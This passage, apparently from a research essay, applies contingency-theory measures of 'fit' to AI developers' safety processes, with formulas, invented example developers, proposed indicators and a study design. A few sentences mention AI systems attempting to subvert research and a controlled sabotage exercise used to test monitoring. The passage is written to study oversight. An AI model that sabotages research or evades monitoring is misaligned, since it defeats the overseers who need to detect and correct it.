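| Moderation | The effect of structure on performance depends on circumstances | Long reviews prevent more incidents when models change unpredictably |
| Mediation | Circumstances affect performance by way of structure | Faster change leads a developer to test more often, and the tests prevent incidents |
| Matching | Two measures stand at corresponding levels | A developer with very unpredictable models has a lot of spare capacity |
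| Gestalts | Several features form a recurring cluster | Developers with few incidents fall into two groups, each with its own mix of rules and staff |
| Profile deviation | An organisation is close to an ideal pattern | A developer is near the recommended level on all five components of process intensity |
| Covariation | Several features vary together because they reflect one approach | Testing, security and training all get stronger as a developer becomes more cautious |

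Contingency theorists mostly treat fit as moderation, meaning that the effect of an organization's structure on its performance depends on its environment. The everyday idea of safety work "keeping up" with progress is closer to matching, which compares the two directly. Profile deviation, which measures how far a set of components is from an ideal profile, suits a safety process with several components.

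### Three formulas and one developer

To test moderation, a researcher fits this equation to data from many developers or releases:

S = a₀ + a₁P + a₂V + a₃PV + e

S is a safety outcome (higher is better), P is process intensity, and V is volatility, meaning either velocity or unpredictability. The researcher estimates the a's from the data, and e is what the equation doesn't explain. One more unit of process changes safety by a₁ + a₃V. If a₁ is −2 and a₃ is 0.5, the extra unit lowers safety by 1 where V is 2 and raises it by 2 where V is 8. An a₃ clearly different from zero is evidence that the effect of process on safety depends on volatility.

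But if each extra unit of process helps less than the last, a researcher may mistake this for an interaction between process and volatility. This can happen when developers with volatile models also have more process, because PV then rises along with P². Venkatraman recommends adding P² and V² to the equation, which earlier studies had not done.

Matching needs only a subtraction:

M = |P − V|

M is the size of the gap between a developer's process (P) and the volatility it faces (V), so zero is a perfect match. The researcher then checks whether developers with a larger M are less safe. But P and V need a common scale. Researchers usually measure how far each developer is above or below the average, but then a developer with average process and average volatility gets a perfect score even if the whole industry does far too little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki,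 2026) makes a similar point about comparing AI's capabilities with people's ability to control them. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable. The formula also drops the sign of P − V, so it can't distinguish underfit (too little process for the volatility) from overfit (too much).

Profile deviation extends the subtraction to several components:

D = √[ Σ bⱼ²(xⱼ − iⱼ)² ]

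Here xⱼ is the developer's level on component j, iⱼ is the ideal level for its circumstances, and bⱼ is the weight of that component.

Suppose three developers all face a volatility of 8 out of 10. The table shows their scores calculated in all three ways, using the values of a₁ and a₃ above, weights of 1, and an invented ideal.

| | Ideal | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
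| Effort | 9 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Frequency | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Formalisation | 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Power to block | 9 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Spare capacity | 8 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Average (P) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Moderation: what process adds to safety (higher is better) | 16 | 16 | 12 | **20** |
| Matching: distance from volatility (lower is better) | 0 | **0** | 2 | 2 |
| Profile deviation: distance from ideal (lower is better) | 0 | 7.1 | **4.7** | 6.5 |

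A different developer ranks first under each formula. Developer A matches its volatility perfectly because its excess of written rules offsets its lack of blocking power in the average, but its profile is the furthest from the ideal. Developer C scores best on moderation because the equation is linear, so more process always helps at this volatility. Developer B scores best on profile deviation even though it has less of everything than the ideal. But if the researcher triples the weight on blocking power and halves the weight on formalisation, C becomes the closest to the ideal at 4.8, followed by B at 7.3 and A at 9.7.

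Venkatraman reports, based on a simulation, that tests of moderation, matching and mediation on the same data have almost no chance of all agreeing. A researcher therefore has to choose a definition before seeing the data. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, a researcher who tried all six definitions would have about a 26% chance of finding "fit" where none existed.

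### The same data, tested three ways

Drazin and Van de Ven compared definitions of fit in *An Examination of Alternative Forms of Fit in Contingency Theory* (1984), a draft of the article they published the next year. They studied 629 work units in public employment offices in California and Wisconsin. Questionnaires measured how uncertain each unit's tasks were and eleven features of its design, such as how standardised the work was and how staff settled conflicts. They measured performance by job satisfaction and output per full-time post. Analyses of satisfaction used 473 of the units, and analyses of output used 230.

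The researchers ran 22 tests of moderation, one for each pairing of eleven features with two outcomes. One was significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. To test a form of matching, they measured how far each feature was from the level that usually went with the unit's uncertainty. Four of the 22 matching tests were significant, one of them in the wrong direction. The researchers attributed all four to chance, perhaps too quickly, since four or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the tests were independent. But the tests overlapped, and the strongest correlation was only about −.17.

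Profile deviation did better. For each level of uncertainty (low, medium and high), the researchers took the average design of the most efficient units as the ideal and measured each unit's distance from it across all eleven features. Distance correlated at −.25 with efficiency and −.14 with satisfaction, and these figures hardly changed when the researchers left out the units used to define the ideal. Even so, a correlation of −.25 means distance accounts for only about 6% of the variation in efficiency.

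The moderation tests may have failed because managers higher up had already fitted the units to their tasks. Almost all units with uncertain work had more expert staff and less standardised procedures, which left few badly matched units to compare. Researchers could face the same problem with AI developers if law and imitation lead them all to adopt similar safety processes. However much fit matters, researchers then couldn't see what a different process would have done.

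Venkatraman and Prescott (1987), in *Environment — Strategy Coalignment*, discuss an earlier study of business strategy that tested 72 pairs of features and found no significant interaction. They object that nobody had specified how many of the 72 had to be significant to support the theory. Their own study measured how far businesses in eight kinds of environment were from an ideal pattern, and it strongly supported the idea that fit improves performance. But departing from almost any common pattern might be associated with poor performance, so Venkatraman suggests checking that distance from the ideal predicts performance better than distance from a random pattern does.

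Profile deviation suits the five components of process intensity best, but both teams derived their ideal profile from the best performers. A catastrophe has never happened, so nobody can identify the developers that are best at avoiding one. Researchers would have to derive the ideal profile from theory or from developers that catch most of their hazards before release.

### Possible indicators

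Some of the necessary figures could come from developers' system cards, risk reports and incident disclosures, while others would need to be reported confidentially. The measures below are proposals, and no developer is known to publish them all.

| Component | Possible measure | Likely source | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Expert days and computing per assessment | System cards, outside reviewers | A long assessment may be mostly waiting |
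| Frequency | Share of consequential changes that got a full assessment | System cards, risk reports | The developer decides which changes are consequential |
| Formalisation | Share of testing steps that a written procedure fixes | Safety policies, internal procedures | Staff may not follow the text |
| Power to block | Share of challenged decisions that changed; date of the last real or practice stop | Risk reports, decision records | Staff may stage easy challenges |
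| Spare capacity | Share of reviewers' time with no planned task | Time records, confidential surveys | Idle staff may lack the right skills |

The measures for power to block draw on *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which calls for developers to show that people actually use their authority. A developer would record who made each important decision, who challenged it beforehand and what happened next. It would publish how many decisions were challenged, changed and stopped. Many stops could mean either that reviewers are vigilant or that earlier work was poor. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is the most informative measure of control. They also want developers to disclose publicly if they have never used or tested their power to stop.

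Outcomes need just as much care.

| Outcome | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found after release | Share of all known hazards that staff or outsiders found only after release, by severity | A developer that stops looking finds none |
| Overdue assessments | Days past the deadline in the developer's own policy | The developer can move the deadline |
| Slow recognition | Days from the first warning sign to an adequate assessment | The first sign is obvious only in hindsight |
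| Releases stopped | Number stopped or postponed, with the reason | A developer may abandon a weak product and call it caution |
| Delays that uncovered nothing | Days of delay from reviews that changed no decision | A clean result can still be useful |

The first measure is a share because a raw count would make developers that search thoroughly look worse. If one developer finds 16 hazards before release and 4 afterwards, its review missed 20% of them. Another that finds only two, both after release, has a lower count, but its review missed both. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar records for the work that AI systems do inside a developer. Staff would note whether a person had reviewed each piece of work, and whether a defect was found during review, after it, or once the work was in use.

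Delays that uncover nothing are the closest thing to a direct measure of overfit, but a single one is weak evidence. If 20 reviews each delay a release by ten days, and one finds a serious hazard while the other 19 find nothing, the developer has accepted 200 days of delay to find one hazard. Whether that is too much depends on how bad the hazard was.

### A response-time ratio

One figure compares the speed of safety work directly with the speed of change:

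R = (days needed to assess a change and install safeguards) / (days between consequential changes)

If a response takes 45 days and changes come every 60 days, R is 0.75. R rises to 1.5 if changes come every 30 days. About twelve changes then arrive each year, but a single team can deal with only about eight, so the backlog grows by about four a year unless the developer handles changes in parallel or delays releases.

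A ratio above one doesn't by itself prove that safety is inadequate. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can postpone deployment until its response is ready. The size and nature of the changes matter as well as their frequency. Sienicki and Sienicki think a lag becomes worrying when developers repeatedly deploy consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain the effects.

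A ratio below one does not prove a good fit either. A quick review may be shallow, and responses may still come late. If changes arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, the queueing formula for release reviews gives a developer with a ratio of 0.75 an average of 45 / (1 − 0.75) = 180 days, or about six months, from a change to the end of the response.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing, for every new generation of a model, how long it takes to build and how long an independent team needs to check it. Suppose each model takes 120 days to build and 60 to check. If several teams build in parallel and finish a model every 40 days, R is 60/40, or 1.5, even though checking a model takes half as long as building it. The build time therefore can't replace the interval between changes. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat their comparison as a warning sign with no natural threshold.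 They care more about "review debt", which builds up when a developer starts on the next model before it has resolved important questions about the last one. The remedy is to publish, in advance, a list of what staff must finish before the next step.

The ratio can also show whether AI is helping safety work as much as it helps research. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying staff about how much AI speeds up their work and comparing safety teams with the teams that build models. Suppose AI cuts the interval between changes from 60 days to 30 but makes the response only 1.2 times as fast. The response time then falls from 45 days to 37.5, but R rises from 0.75 to 1.25, so safety staff would report working faster even though they were falling behind.

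Such surveys are cheap but subjective, so Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Several could help a developer measure fit, including how researchers divide their time, how many people work on each team, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. If the list of unsupervised actions grew while the time spent on oversight shrank, that would be an early sign of underfit.

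A developer could manipulate all these numbers. It could lower R, for example, by calling fewer changes consequential, starting the clock late or narrowing the review. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have an outside supervisor keep the clocks and the raw records, because the company can influence both figures.

### Obstacles to a proper test

There are very few developers to compare. Among the twelve whose policies METR compared, a correlation would have to be stronger than about .58 to be statistically significant. A study would need about 120 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the −.25 found in the employment offices.

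Disasters are also too rare to use as the outcome measure. Even after 120 releases without one, the chance of a disaster could still be as high as 2.5% per release, at 95% confidence. Researchers have to measure lesser hazards instead, and the habits that catch those may not prevent the worst events.

Developers choose much of what outsiders see. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share flattering results for marketing and recruitment, but to resist publishing how often their AI systems have tried to subvert research.

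Cause and effect are hard to separate because a safety process changes the pace it is supposed to match. Suppose a developer lengthens its reviews from 30 days to 60 and holds every release until its review ends. Its releases now come every 60 days, so a researcher who looked only at release dates would conclude that long reviews suit slow-moving developers, when the reviews had caused the slowness. Measuring pace by the dates when new versions are ready inside the company would help.

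Developers also change their safety processes in response to danger. They review their most capable models longest, and those models probably have the most hazards. Longer reviews could therefore be correlated with more hazards even if every extra day of review made the model safer, just as patients who take the most medicine are often the sickest.

### A feasible study

A study could compare changes to models, since there are many more of these than there are developers. Six developers that each made eight consequential changes a year would supply 96 in two years. Changes at one company share its staff and habits, so the 96 would not be independent. If a fifth of the variation in outcomes came from differences between companies, they would provide only about as much information as 24 independent changes for comparing one company with another. The researchers should therefore mainly compare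 each developer with itself at different times. This would also address Venkatraman's complaint that most measures of fit capture a single moment, even though fit keeps changing.

Before the study starts, the researchers and developers would fix in writing what counts as a consequential change, when each clock starts and stops, and which test of fit will decide the result. For every change, the developer would record the number of days since the last one to measure velocity. Its staff would also record their forecasts of the automated test results, and the gap between forecast and result would measure unpredictability separately.

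Random assignment would deal with the problem of cause and effect. Every change would get the developer's full normal review, so no model would get less protection than usual, and a randomly chosen half would also get several days of unscripted exploration by specialists. Changes whose test results surprised the staff would be randomized separately from those whose results matched the forecast.

To avoid waiting for real accidents, the researchers could plant faults in a test copy of each model and its safeguards, then count how many the reviewers found. Chan and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which a developer instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and measures how often its monitoring detects the attempt.

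With five planted faults per change, the study would have 480 faults. Suppose half the changes were surprising, and the normal review found 60% of the faults in both kinds. If unscripted exploration raised this to 65% for the predictable changes and 90% for the surprising ones, its benefit would be 25 percentage points larger for the surprising changes, which is moderation. That difference would be about three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) if reviewers found each fault independently of the others. The study could detect only a strong effect, and would probably miss a difference of 10 points.

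The planted faults would include only those somebody had thought of, and reviewers might search harder once they knew of the study. The researchers should therefore also follow each released model for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and count the real hazards that emerged. They would record the days of delay as well, because finding a few more faults may not justify the added time.

The developers would have to trust whoever held the data. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics and consider publishing only industry-wide totals. At Anthropic, the outside evaluators who already have employee-like access could collect the records. A single developer could also start alone by running the random assignment on its own changes, but with only 16 changes in two years, it would learn more about running such a study than about fit.
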